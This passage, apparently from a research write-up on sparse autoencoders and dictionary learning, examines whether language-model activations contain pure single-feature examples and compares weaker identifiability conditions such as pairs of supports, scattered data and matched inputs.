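The most favourable dictionary for 768 dimensions has 768 features of length one, all at right angles to each other. K and σ are then both 1, so the tolerated contamination is, up to a constant, 1/√768, or about 0.036.

The constant matters a great deal. With the numbers from the proof of Gillis and Vavasis, the limit is

1 / (2√767 × 81) ≈ 0.00022

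and a selected point can be up to 81 times as far from its feature as the largest error. If one other feature supplies all of the contamination, a limit of 0.036 corresponds to a purity score of about 0.97, and a limit of 0.00022 to a score of about 0.9998.

Less favourable dictionaries need even purer examples. The table uses the same constants and features of length one.

| Features in 768 dimensions | σ | Tolerated contamination | Error multiplied by up to |
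|---|---|---|---|
| 768 at right angles | 1 | 0.00022 | 81 |
| 384 random directions | about 0.29 | 0.000008 | about 930 |
| 768 random directions | about 0.001 | under 10⁻¹¹ | tens of millions |
| More than 768 | 0 | none | no limit |

The last row is the rank obstacle again. The theorem gives a worst-case guarantee, so the algorithm may also work on data that fall well short of these limits, but this is not guaranteed.

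### The GPT-2 figures

In the GPT-2 activations that Giglemiani and colleagues examined, the strongest latent had a 49 percent share on average, the second had 10 percent, and about 19 others had the rest. Suppose these are shares of the summed coefficients and the directions are at right angles. The other latents then add up to a vector of length

√(0.10² + 19 × 0.0216²) ≈ 0.137

Dividing by 0.49 gives a contamination of 0.28 relative to the strongest latent's contribution. This is about eight times the limit of 0.036 and more than a thousand times the limit with the proof's constants, even though the activation's cosine similarity with that latent's direction is as high as 0.96.

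The distance of 0.28 is an underestimate, because it comes from scaling the activation until its strongest coefficient is 1. The coefficients then add up to about 2, but the theorem allows at most 1. If we scale them to add up to 1, the strongest coefficient is 0.49 and the activation is 0.53 away from the feature.

Giglemiani and colleagues don't make clear which shares they report, writing only of the "latent activation norm". They could mean shares of the squared length of the coefficient vector, in which case the contamination is about 1.0, the cosine similarity is 0.70, and the purity score is about 0.18 instead of 0.49. They can't mean each coefficient divided by the vector's ordinary length, because the squares of those ratios must add up to 1, and the squares for 21 latents with the reported shares add up to at most 0.44.

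Assuming right angles is also favourable. With the average overlaps that Giglemiani and colleagues measured, contamination under the first reading is about 0.61.

All of these figures describe an average activation, so they show only how far the best examples would have to differ from ordinary ones.

### Why a high cosine can still fail

For small angles, the cosine changes much more slowly than the contamination. A contamination of 0.036 corresponds to a cosine of 0.9994, so a cosine of 0.96 allows much more contamination from other features.

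Small amounts of contamination also accumulate over the rounds of the algorithm. Suppose that 767 features are at right angles, and that the best example of each also contains a little of one further feature, v. Let v be at a right angle to the rest and short enough that the algorithm reaches it last. Each round removes the selected example's direction from all the data, and with it a small part of v. If each example has contamination c, the fraction of v's length that remains after 767 rounds is

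1 / √(1 + 767c²)

At c = 0.036, v keeps 71 percent of its length, or half of its squared length. At c = 0.28, it keeps only 13 percent. Another activation with a modest error in that last direction could then be longer than what is left of v, and the algorithm would select it instead. The guarantee includes a √r because contamination too small to matter in one round can add up over hundreds of rounds until the algorithm misses a feature.

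GPT-2 seems to tolerate more mixing than successive projection does. When Giglemiani and colleagues gradually replaced one activation with another, the final layer usually changed most sharply only after the new activation made up 30 percent of the mix. So an input could be pure enough for GPT-2 to treat as an example of one thing but still too mixed for successive projection.

### More tolerant algorithms

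Several variants tolerate more error, but they mostly address problems other than contamination. Barbarino and Gillis describe a version that runs successive projection once, uses the result to transform the data so that the features are closer to right angles, and then runs successive projection again. The error then grows with K/σ instead of its square. This helps when features overlap heavily, but not for the ideal dictionary, whose features are already at right angles.

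Another variant, from *Successive Nonnegative Projection Algorithm for Robust Nonnegative Blind Source Separation* (2013), can find every corner of the data even when there are more corners than dimensions, but it is slower than the original.

*Improved Algorithm and Bounds for Successive Projection* (Jin, Moryoussef and colleagues, 2024) handles strong noise and outliers by denoising the data points before running successive projection. Averaging neighbouring points tends to cancel random errors, but it doesn't remove a second feature that often occurs with the first.

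Outliers are a separate difficulty. Gillis and Vavasis propose extracting extra points and then discarding those that contribute little to the rest of the data. But this requires that the total number of features and outliers not exceed the number of dimensions, so with 768 features in 768 dimensions, the method can't handle any outliers.

The older methods based on linear programming have a better guarantee. According to Gillis and Vavasis's comparison, the tolerance of the method from *Computing a Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* depends on how far each feature is from the weighted averages of the others, and it doesn't shrink as features are added. The √r therefore comes from the fast algorithm rather than from separability itself. But the slower method remains impractical for large sets of activations.

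### Archetypal SAEs

A dictionary can also be built from real activations without requiring them to be pure. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) tried this on image models because ordinary SAEs were unstable. When they trained the same type of SAE repeatedly on activations from the image model DINOv2, the matched directions from different runs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.54.

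In an archetypal SAE, each dictionary entry must be a weighted average of activations. All of the weight can go on one activation, so if the data were separable, meaning it contained a pure example of each feature, the dictionary could contain the true features. Finding the extreme activations was intractable, so Fel and colleagues replaced the data with 32,000 cluster centres, each the average of a group of similar activations. They also tried selecting unusual points, and computing the corners of the data after reducing it to ten dimensions, but cluster centres worked best. A relaxed version lets each entry move a short distance from its weighted average.

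Cluster centres are a poor place to look for pure examples, because averaging pulls the centres away from the corners. A rare pure example would have little effect on its cluster's average.

Fel and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between each dictionary entry and the nearest real activation. The average was about 0.45 (an angle of 63 degrees) for an ordinary SAE and 0.57 for semi-nonnegative matrix factorization, a very different method. If the SAE's entries were true features and each had a pure example, the similarity should be close to 1 once the constant b is removed. The SAE result is therefore some evidence against pure examples, at least relative to that SAE's dictionary.

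The relaxed archetypal SAE scored 0.94, but this isn't evidence for pure examples, because its entries are close to real activations by design and those activations could just as easily be mixtures. The dictionaries in this comparison had 2,000 entries and were 90 percent sparse, so a typical activation used about 200 entries.

A second experiment is more informative about purity. Fel and colleagues made twelve sets of collages, each collage showing four different objects from a set of 9 to 20, so no object ever appeared alone. They checked whether some latent could detect each object. Archetypal SAEs were right 94 to 96 percent of the time, compared with 81 to 83 percent for ordinary SAEs of the same type. Always answering "absent" would be right 56 to 80 percent of the time, depending on the number of objects, so the ordinary SAEs' scores are weaker than they look. The archetypal SAEs learned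 to detect objects without a pure example of any of them. The test didn't measure whether they recovered the objects' directions, which is harder than detection.

### Where the stability came from

The stability result was flawed. Brzozowski and Chung (2026) point out in *Ablating Archetypes* that every archetypal run started from the same cluster centres. The dictionaries were therefore identical before training, so their similarity afterwards is not evidence that training led them to the same answer.

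To separate the two explanations, they gave an ordinary SAE the same starting dictionary. They used DINOv2 and Pythia-160m, a small language model. In the table, a distance of 0 means two runs produced the same dictionary.

| SAE | Starting dictionary | Distance, DINOv2 | Distance, Pythia | Variance explained, Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Random | 0.433 | 0.200 | 94% |
| Archetypal | Shared cluster centres | 0.243 | 0.170 | 76% |
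| Ordinary | Shared cluster centres | 0.068 | 0.112 | 91% |

The ordinary SAE with the shared start was the most stable of the three. When Brzozowski and Chung gave each run its own random start on Pythia, ordinary SAEs also converged faster than archetypal ones. After 50 million tokens, two ordinary dictionaries were about 0.17 apart by a slightly different measure, compared with 0.35 for two archetypal ones.

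The similarity measure added to the confusion. Activations tend to share a large average component, so any two cluster centres point in somewhat similar directions when measured from the origin. On Pythia, the average cosine similarity between centres was 0.36 before Brzozowski and Chung subtracted the average activation, and 0.002 afterwards. Fel and colleagues say they standardised the data, which would have removed the problem, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public code. If the published scores came from that code, the distances to the nearest real activation are doubtful too. The shared component could make 0.94 too high, and 0.45 too low for entries that don't contain it.

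Brzozowski and Chung tested one class of images (rabbits) and one layer of Pythia, with one set of training settings. They leave open whether archetypal SAEs have other benefits, so the collage result still stands.

Their Pythia result is weak evidence against pure examples, even though the archetypal dictionary explained much less of the variance. In the experiment that tracked the runs over training, they grouped 500,000 activations into 4,096 clusters, about 120 per cluster. Averaging on that scale would hide any isolated pure examples.

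### Triangles in Gemma 2

Another search, described in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026), looked for corners within small groups of latents. It built on earlier work on transformers trained on artificial sequences. A process with a few hidden states generates each sequence, and the transformer has to infer the current state from the tokens. Its activations form a simplex, such as a triangle for three states or a tetrahedron for four. Each corner represents certainty about one state, and the points between corners represent uncertainty. An input at a corner is therefore like a pure example of one state.

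Levinson looked for the same shapes in Gemma 2 9B, using an SAE with 16,384 latents at layer 20. Levinson first sorted the latents into 512 or 768 groups with similar directions, then kept only each group's contribution to each activation and fitted simplexes with different numbers of corners. Thirteen groups, of 4 to 26 latents each, looked like good candidates, eleven for triangles and two for tetrahedra.

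A group of latents can fill out a triangle even if the network doesn't use the triangle. Levinson therefore tested whether a point's position in the simplex predicted the next token better than the best single latent in the group. Five of the 13 candidates passed on inputs either near the corners or in the interior, and two passed on both.

None of the three comparison groups made from randomly assigned latents passed, according to the text and the reported values, although one table caption mentions a pass. With only three groups, this is weak evidence. If real and random groups were equally likely to pass, all five passes would still fall among the real groups about 29 percent of the time. The fact that only three random groups looked enough like a simplex to be tested is somewhat stronger evidence.

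The most convincing candidate has six latents and seems to represent grammatical person. Its corners correspond to third-person, first-person and second-person text. Pushing activations towards a chosen corner changed the generated text as intended 42 percent of the time. This was the best result of any group, although one random group reached 36 percent.

Levinson calls the second-person corner a "phantom vertex". Of the 10,536 inputs near a corner, 8,258 were near this one, but a language model that judged the texts could rarely recognise them as second-person. Levinson interprets the corner as a common default state rather than a distinct meaning. Such a corner can arise even in the simple linear model. If two features have coefficients that add up to at most one, the activations fill a triangle whose corners are the two features and the point where both are absent. This may not explain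 the second-person corner, since each corner had one or two latents that were mainly active there. Either way, thousands of inputs can lie near a corner without being pure examples of any feature.

The other corners don't supply pure examples either. Levinson removed all latents outside the group before fitting the simplex, so an input at a corner is pure only within that group. Because the SAE has about 68 active latents per token, an input at a corner of a six-latent group normally has dozens of others active too.

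Levinson's test on artificial data shows that such partial purity can be enough to find structure. A small transformer learned sequences in which every token combined the output of five independent processes, yet the method still found a separate group of latents for each process. Predictions of the hidden states from these groups explained between 31 and 89 percent of the variance.

### Factorization without pure examples

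Semi-nonnegative matrix factorization doesn't look for corners at all. Shafran and colleagues apply it to the neurons inside a model's feed-forward blocks. They write the table of neuron activations A, with one column per token, as

A ≈ ZY

where each column of Z is a feature and each column of Y contains the nonnegative coefficients for one token. Starting from random numbers, the method alternately improves Z and Y to reduce the reconstruction error. It also sets all but the largest entries of each feature to zero, so that every feature involves relatively few neurons.

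None of these steps requires a token with only one nonzero coefficient, so mixtures can produce useful directions, though those directions may not be the true ones.

The features matched their descriptions especially well in the first layer of Llama 3.1 and GPT-2. Shafran and colleagues suspect that activations there contain fewer entangled concepts because they have passed through fewer attention layers. Evidence from single-token latents also suggests that activations are purest near the start of a network.

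They also found that the features for different weekdays share a core set of neurons, and each feature has some neurons of its own. If the shared part is a feature for weekdays in general, the Monday feature, like the labrador feature, never occurs alone.

The coefficients in Y are enough to calculate a purity score for every token. Shafran and colleagues use them to find the tokens that activate each feature most strongly, but do not report purity scores.

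### No direct test so far

A limited literature search found no study that runs successive projection, or another algorithm based on separability, directly on language-model activations. Two methods come close. Levinson's method for grouping latents starts with QR decomposition with column pivoting, which selects the same columns as successive projection, according to Barbarino and Gillis. But Levinson applies it to the directions in an SAE's dictionary, not to activations. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) builds a dictionary from real language-model activations but doesn't require them to be pure.

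Computing limits don't explain the gap. Selecting 768 points from 10 million GPT-2 activations would take about 35 trillion arithmetic operations, which a single modern GPU can do in minutes.

Interpreting the result would be harder, since the algorithm returns 768 activations whether or not any of them is pure. A useful test would first discard the extremely long activations at first tokens and punctuation marks. It would then score the purity of each selected activation with several SAEs of different sizes, counting the reconstruction error as a contribution, and compare the scores with those of randomly chosen activations. If the selected activations were no purer than the random ones, an activation's position would be a poor guide to its purity in that layer. High scores in every SAE would be the first direct evidence that corners of real activation data contain nearly pure examples.

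## Which weaker conditions could do the work of pure examples?

We can find a feature's direction from two kinds of mixed input if it is the only feature they share. Suppose three features have directions at right angles. Activations that contain only features 1 and 2 lie in one plane, and those that contain only features 1 and 3 lie in another. The planes cross along the direction of feature 1, so we can find it without an example of feature 1 alone.

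We need at least two activations from each plane to determine the planes, and we need to know which activations come from the same plane. With only one from each, such as (3, 2, 0) and (3, 0, 1), we have two different directions and no way to single out (1, 0, 0).

*On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) gives an example with six features in five dimensions. Five of the features are at right angles to one another, and the sixth is the sum of the first, third and fifth. The features are arranged in a ring, and every activation combines two neighbours, so none is pure. Each pair of neighbours spans a plane, and each feature still lies where two of these planes cross. The paper's theorem guarantees that the dictionary is unique, given 16 suitably varied activations from each plane, or 96 in total. A search for corners would miss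 the sixth feature even if the data contained a pure example of it.

### Why pairs are easier to find

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, use this idea to study when two SAEs must agree. Their richness condition requires that, for every feature, two randomly drawn inputs have some chance of sharing that feature and no others.

If features are independent and both inputs contain feature i, the chance that they share no other feature is

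product of (1 − pⱼ²) over every j other than i

where pⱼ is the share of inputs on which feature j is active. The corresponding formula for a pure example has pⱼ in place of pⱼ². Squaring makes a small frequency far smaller, so rare features hardly ever spoil a pair.

If there are 100,000 equally frequent features and 20 are active on an average input, each feature is active on 0.02 percent of inputs. Two inputs that contain feature i share no other active feature about 99.6 percent of the time, but the chance that feature i is the only active feature on an input that contains it is about 2 in a billion.

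Frequent features lower the chances more. If we add 50 independent features that are each active on 30 percent of inputs, the chance for a pair falls to 0.91⁵⁰, or about 1 percent, and the chance of a pure example falls to about 4 in 10¹⁷. A feature that occurs 10,000 times would still have many suitable pairs, because its occurrences form about 50 million pairs. But a feature that occurs only eight times forms 28 pairs, so we would expect about 0.25 suitable pairs.

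Garfinkle and Hillar's condition is weaker and would usually cover this feature too. It requires only that no other feature appears in every support containing the feature. For example, any two of the supports {i, a, b}, {i, b, c} and {i, a, c} share a second feature, but all three share only i. In the example with eight occurrences, another feature that is active 30 percent of the time has a 0.3⁸ chance of being in all eight supports. Even with 50 such features, the eight supports share only feature i more than 99 percent of the time.

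Neither condition helps with a feature that always occurs with its parent. However many labrador inputs we compare, they all share the dog feature too. Other breeds can reveal the dog direction, and the labrador inputs can reveal the plane that contains both directions, but the labrador direction could be anywhere else in that plane. Two thirds of the features in SynthSAEBench have this problem. Strict hierarchies like these also violated Dorrell's stability condition when he applied a GPT-2 SAE to the wrong layers.

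### What else the theorem requires

Richness alone does not determine a dictionary. Nelson and colleagues also assume that when the features from any two observed supports are combined, they are not too far from right angles. More exactly, if z is any set of coefficients on those features and Dz is the activation they produce, then

(1 − δ)|z|² ≤ |Dz|² ≤ (1 + δ)|z|²

for some δ below 1. This rules out accidental crossings. Any two planes through the origin in three dimensions cross along a line, even if they have no feature in common. The assumption permits many more features than dimensions, because it covers only the features in two supports at a time.

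The coefficients within each support must also vary freely enough to fill a region with positive volume. Donoho and Stodden's Swimmer images show why. Two images with the same left-arm position share no other limb position 42 percent of the time, so pairs that isolate a limb position are common (if we treat the torso as part of the constant b). But every limb always has the same brightness, so we could add any pattern to all the left-arm features and subtract it from all the right-arm features without changing any image. If the brightness of each limb varied independently, the added and subtracted patterns would no longer cancel.

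In language models, the same set of active features may never occur often enough to show this variation. There are about 4 × 10⁸¹ ways to choose 20 features from 100,000, but perhaps only 10¹³ tokens of training text. The theorem assumes unlimited data, so it avoids this problem. Garfinkle and Hillar calculate how many samples their guarantee needs, and their general formula gives more than 10¹⁰¹ for 4,096 features with 40 active.

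The remaining important assumption is that both SAEs reconstruct every activation accurately. With 40 active latents, the formula allows an error of at most about 0.7 percent of the longest activation's length. The SAEs that Nelson and colleagues trained on Pythia-160m had typical errors of around 40 percent.

When all the assumptions hold, the two dictionaries are the same up to order and sign, apart from differences that shrink in proportion to the reconstruction error. The coefficients match too. This shows that the SAEs agree with each other, and Nelson and colleagues don't claim that the SAEs have found the true features. But the proof doesn't depend on how either dictionary was trained. If the network's own features and coefficients satisfied the assumptions, they could replace one SAE's, and the other SAE would have to match them.

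After the paper's acceptance, the researchers checked most of the argument in Lean, a program that verifies proofs, with help from GPT-6 Astra. They found that their original assumption about varied coefficients was too weak. It guaranteed a varied batch of inputs with the same support in one SAE, but the proof requires those inputs to also share a support in the other SAE, and the current version corrects this. The Lean proof also showed that they could drop a second part of the richness condition, which required any two features to appear in supports with nothing in common.

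### Do retrained SAEs agree?

Nelson and colleagues trained several SAEs on the same data from different random starting points. Their baseline keeps the 40 largest coefficients of each activation. They then allowed negative coefficients, next penalised overlap between directions that might be active together, and finally replaced the encoder with one that refines its output over five steps.

They tested these SAEs on artificial data with 4,096 random features in 768 dimensions, and on activations from layer 12 of Pythia-160m. In the table, "similarity" is the average cosine similarity between matched directions from different runs, and "shared latents" is the fraction of latents active in either run that are active in both.

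| SAE | Similarity, artificial data | Shared latents, artificial data | Similarity, Pythia | Shared latents, Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.606 | 11% | 0.813 | 40% |
| With negative coefficients | 0.935 | 49% | 0.873 | 63% |
| With overlap penalty added | 0.933 | 49% | 0.858 | 53% |
| With five-step encoder added | 0.999 | 99.7% | 0.797 | 38% |

The last SAE learned almost the same dictionary every time on artificial data, although every activation was a mixture and there were more than five features per dimension. Stable results in a setting like this therefore do not require pure examples. The baseline's poor score is less informative because the artificial coefficients could take negative values, which the baseline could not represent directly.

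On Pythia, two runs shared about 23 of 40 latents on a typical token, and allowing negative coefficients raised that to about 31. The five-step encoder gave the best reconstructions but the least stable dictionary. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training has trouble finding the best solution. Because the reconstruction errors are far above the theorem's limit, the disagreement between runs isn't evidence that Pythia's features lack suitable pairs.

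Researchers could easily check this directly by sampling pairs of inputs that activate each latent in a published SAE and counting how often the two inputs share no other latent. Absorption would inflate that count. If a labrador latent has absorbed the dog feature, two labrador inputs may share only that latent even though they share two features, labrador and dog.

### Grouping inputs by feature

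An algorithm does not need repeated supports if it collects every input that contains a given feature, whatever else is active. *New Algorithms for Learning Incoherent and Overcomplete Dictionaries* (Arora, Ge and Moitra, 2013) does this with an "identifying pair", two inputs whose supports share exactly one feature.

Their algorithm first connects any two inputs whose activations have a large inner product, since these probably share a feature. It then picks a connected pair and gathers all the inputs that have many connections in common with both. If the pair shares only feature i, the resulting group contains the inputs with feature i. If it shares i and j, the group contains the inputs with either feature. To remove these mixed groups, the algorithm discards any group that contains a smaller one. Within each remaining group, the feature's direction is the one along which the activations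 vary most. *A Clustering Approach to Learn Sparsely-Used Overcomplete Dictionaries* (2013) also recovers a feature from pairs of inputs that share only that feature.

The algorithm would never form a separate group for the labrador feature. Any two labrador examples also share the dog feature, so the algorithm would group all the dog examples together.

The method works with more features than dimensions, but overlap between features limits how many can be active. Arora and colleagues get their best result by assuming that coefficients are positive and negative equally often, or at least average to zero, so that interference tends to cancel. Nonnegative coefficients don't cancel in this way. Without cancellation, and with all coefficients equal to 1, their test for a shared feature is reliable if

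(number of active features)² × largest overlap < 1/2

where overlap is the cosine similarity between two feature directions. If the largest overlap were 0.036, a typical value for two random directions in 768 dimensions, this would allow three active features. With 20 active features, no overlap could exceed 0.00125. These are worst-case limits, but they are a long way from the counts in language models.

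Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan (2018), in *Towards Learning Sparsely Used Dictionaries with Arbitrary Supports*, allow far more active features but require every set of three features to sometimes occur together, which is almost the opposite of purity. They prove that this condition determines the dictionary when the directions are well spread and each coefficient is equally likely to be positive or negative, although their method for finding the dictionary may take exponential time. They also construct a case in which every pair of features occurs together but the dictionary is still ambiguous.

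Language probably doesn't satisfy the condition on triples. Features that exclude one another, such as those for French and German words, would violate it. The number of triples is also a problem, because 24,576 features form about 2.5 trillion of them. If 20 features were active each time, the 8 billion activations that Bricken and colleagues used would contain about 9 trillion triples in total. That is fewer than four per possible triple on average, and common features would account for most of them.

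Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan's proof includes a test that could still be useful. The test uses a histogram of a candidate direction's inner products with many activations. If the direction is a true feature in their model, the values form separate clusters for inputs with and without the feature. On a real network, a clear gap between clusters would support the candidate, but the lack of a gap would not rule it out, because a feature's strength might vary continuously down to zero.

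### A guarantee for SAE training

Nelson and colleagues' theorem compares finished SAEs but doesn't show that training will produce one with the required properties. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) proves a result about training itself. In its model, each activation is a random combination of a limited number of features with nonnegative coefficients, and there can be more features than dimensions.

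This description does not require a feature to occur alone. The motivating example is a sentence about a muddy footprint and a broken window, in which a model has to combine both ideas to predict the word "burglary".

Their algorithm adjusts each latent's offset during training so that the latent fires neither too often nor too rarely. This adjustment replaces the usual penalty on coefficients. They prove that a simplified version recovers all the features when the data come from their statistical model and meet further conditions. A practical version, tested on language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, learned more consistent features across runs than SAEs that keep a fixed number of coefficients.

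We would expect dictionaries from different runs to agree if the model's assumptions were roughly right, but wrong dictionaries could also agree because their training rewards the same mistake. For example, when a child feature always occurs with its parent, every run may blend them. Researchers could test the assumption of random combinations more directly by checking whether features occur together about as often as chance predicts. GPT-2's latents already seem to fail this test, since artificial activations built from independently chosen latents behaved differently from real ones.

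### Averaging nearly pure examples

Smoothed separability still relies on examples near the corners, but uses many for each feature instead of one. *Smoothed Separable Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Nadisic, Gillis and Kervazo, 2021) modifies successive projection this way. In each round, the algorithm finds the longest remaining vector, collects the p data points that extend farthest in its direction, and takes their average or median as the feature.

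This condition is stricter than separability in that it requires many good examples of every feature, but each example can be less pure. Under favourable assumptions, the typical GPT-2 activation had a contamination of about 0.28. The limit for successive projection is about 0.036, ignoring constants. If the contamination of different examples were independent and averaged to zero, averaging p examples would divide it by √p, so about 60 examples would be enough to reach that limit. With the constants from the proof, it would take about 1.6 million.

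Real contamination does not average to zero, because the companions' coefficients are nonnegative. If a companion is present in 30 percent of the examples, the average keeps 30 percent of its typical contribution no matter how many examples we add. Subtracting the average of the whole dataset removes this remainder if the companion is equally common and equally strong elsewhere. A companion that occurs mainly with the target remains, and one that is always present with the same strength relative to the target doesn't shrink. Pan, Leplat and colleagues (2025), in *A Provably-Correct and Robust Convex Model for Smooth Separable NMF*, make the same point about noise, which averaging reduces if the errors are independent but not if all the examples have the same error.

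In tests on artificial mixtures of the spectra of ten real materials, Nadisic and colleagues found that averaging improved the results until p became so large that the algorithm started to include mixtures. The median was less sensitive to this problem, because bad examples have little effect on it as long as they are a minority.

Their algorithms require independent directions, so they can't handle superposition. The method of Pan and colleagues requires only that no feature be a nonnegative combination of the others. This allows more features than dimensions in special arrangements, such as directions spaced around the surface of a cone, but not when the features surround the origin. The method also uses a table with one row and one column per data point, so a million activations would require a trillion entries.

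Averaging can still improve a candidate direction from an SAE. Researchers could average a latent's purest examples separately in novels, code and encyclopedia articles, and compare the results. If the averages differed, a likely cause would be co-occurring features specific to each source. Similar averages would be weaker evidence that the direction is pure, because a parent feature would be present in all three.

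### Data spread along the edges

If no data lie near the corners, we may still be able to find them from the shape of the data. Suppose there are three features and the coefficients of each activation sum to one, so the data lie in a triangle. Each edge contains the activations that lack one particular feature. If enough data lie along all three edges, we can extend the edges until they meet at the corners.

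Minimum-volume methods estimate the features by finding the smallest triangle that contains the data, or its higher-dimensional equivalent. Suppose the true triangle has sides of length 1, and each edge contains two activations, one with weights of 0.75 and 0.25 on the edge's two features and the other with those weights swapped. The six points form a hexagon. Extending three of its sides gives the true triangle, and extending the other three gives an upside-down triangle with sides of length 1.25. The true triangle is smaller, so the method finds it without a pure example.

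With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the upside-down triangle has sides of only 0.8, and the method chooses the wrong features. The two triangles are the same size when the larger weight is exactly two thirds. A sufficiently scattered condition formally requires the data to spread widely enough to rule out such alternatives. For a triangle, this roughly means the region spanned by the data must contain the circle inscribed in the triangle.

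This approach makes good use of sparsity, the fact that most features are absent from most inputs. A feature that is always active is a problem because no data lie on the edge where it is absent.

But the argument requires independent directions. A set of 24,576 features in 768 dimensions doesn't form a simplex, so its simplex volume is zero and there is nothing to minimise. *BLISS* (2026) describes a related guarantee that allows negative coefficients, but it also applies to dictionaries with independent directions. *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* (2018) proves that a dictionary is identifiable given enough data spread well over the subspaces that each omit one feature. It leaves the case of more features than dimensions to future work.

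The conditions could still hold within a small group of features that are independent of one another. Levinson's search for triangles in Gemma 2 used such groups. To check a group, researchers could fit the smallest simplex to each half of the data and see whether the corners agree. They would first need an SAE to isolate the group's contribution to each activation.

### Changing one property at a time

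Instead of looking for inputs that contain one feature, researchers can construct two inputs that differ in one feature. If x and x′ are their activations, then

x′ − x = (change in zᵢ)wᵢ + contributions of any other changes + error

Subtracting one activation from the other cancels the constant b and every feature with the same coefficient in both inputs. If only feature i changes, the difference is a pure example of feature i, even when each input contains dozens of features.

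This is the only approach here that can separate a child feature from its parent. In the earlier example, a labrador has activation (1, 1) and a dog of unspecified breed has activation (1, 0). Subtracting the second from the first leaves (0, 1), which is the labrador feature. The method works with any number of features because it recovers one direction at a time.

But changing only one feature is hard. Replacing "dog" with "labrador" in a sentence also changes the word's spelling, its frequency and perhaps how many tokens it has. Comparing activations at a later word that is the same in both sentences avoids some of these differences, if the model still represents the breed there. Even a small edit can have wider effects. *Beyond a Bag of Features* found that adding an adjective can switch off latents that were active on the noun alone.

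Some properties have no neutral version. Every ordinary word has a first letter, so changing an initial S to an initial T removes one feature and adds another. The difference between the activations then mixes two features and has a purity score of about 0.5, however carefully we match everything else. Comparing French with English has the same problem if the network has a feature for each language.

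Averaging over many pairs helps when the unwanted changes vary, as it does with top examples from several sources. With pairs, these changes can even cancel completely, because differences, unlike coefficients, can be negative.

To check the result, researchers could run both inputs through several SAEs and apply the purity score to the changes in the coefficients, counting the change in reconstruction error as another contribution. The main limitation is that researchers can use matched inputs only to measure features they already suspect exist, not to discover new ones.

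The table compares these conditions with one another.

| Condition | What the data must contain | What it recovers | More features than dimensions? | Possible check on a real model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of supports | Two supports that share only the feature, with varied coefficients in each | The dictionary and coefficients, up to order and sign | Yes, if features in any two supports overlap little | Count how often two inputs that activate a latent share no other latent |
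| Larger groups of supports | Supports that together share only the feature, with many varied inputs for each | The dictionary and coefficients, up to order and scale | Yes, with a similar limit on dependence | Find the latents common to all inputs that activate a given latent |
| Random sparse mixtures | Few active features, in varied combinations | The dictionary | Yes, usually with limits on overlap | Retrain, compare dictionaries, and test whether latents co-occur at chance rates |
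| Smoothed separability | Many nearly pure examples of each feature, with unrelated contamination | An averaged direction for each feature | Only if no feature is a nonnegative combination of the others | Compare averages from unrelated sources |
| Scattered data | Widely spread inputs, including many that lack each feature | The dictionary | No | Fit small groups of features on separate halves of the data |
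| Matched inputs | Two inputs that differ in one feature | The direction of one chosen feature | Yes | Score the purity of the difference with several SAEs |
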